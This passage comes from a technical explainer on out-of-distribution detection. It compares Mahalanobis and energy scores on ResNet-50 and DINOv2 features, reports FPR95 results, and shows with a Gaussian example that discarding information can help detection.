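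Yang and colleagues have no separate theorem for the Mahalanobis score, but they argue that it fails too, using a version that adds a constant λ to every variance. In that version, the perpendicular part contributes at most about τ²/λ, which is small only if λ is large compared with τ². With τ² = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001, the contribution can reach 100. The original score adds no constant, so dividing by tiny variances can turn a small displacement into a large distance.

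Measurements on eight datasets support the description of the features better than the claim that all scores fail. On six of the datasets, the variance was spread over about as many directions as there were classes. A ResNet-50 trained on Colon effectively used 5.2 of its 2,048 feature directions for six classes. On Rock, where images within a class vary a lot, the figure was 308 for five classes. But OOD features had a larger perpendicular part than familiar ones in 38 of 40 runs, so the two kinds of features still differed slightly. On out-of-domain images, the Mahalanobis score had an average FPR95 of 25.6%, compared with 52.7% for the energy score.

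Yang and colleagues then trained the ResNet-50 to predict both the label and the part of DINOv2's features that does not separate the classes. This lowered the out-of-domain FPR95 to 13.9% for the Mahalanobis score and 41.7% for the energy score. On held-out classes from the same domain, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 fell from 70.1% to 59.1%, which is still poor.

### When the lost information does no harm

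A detector can still work with a many-to-one feature map if the features keep the difference it must detect. In the 2026 experiments, the Mahalanobis score on DINOv2's unmodified features had an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains and 81.2% on held-out classes. The features capture the kind of picture well, but not the finer differences between classes needed to detect held-out ones.

Discarding information can even improve OOD detection. Suppose familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, while OOD inputs have mean 5 and variance 1 in the first coordinate, and mean 0 and variance 0.8 in each of the others. The log density under the familiar distribution is about 295 nats higher on average for OOD inputs, so using low density to detect them gives an AUROC of practically zero. A network that keeps only the first coordinate loses nearly all the information about the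 input, yet the density of that one feature separates the two groups with an AUROC above 0.999.
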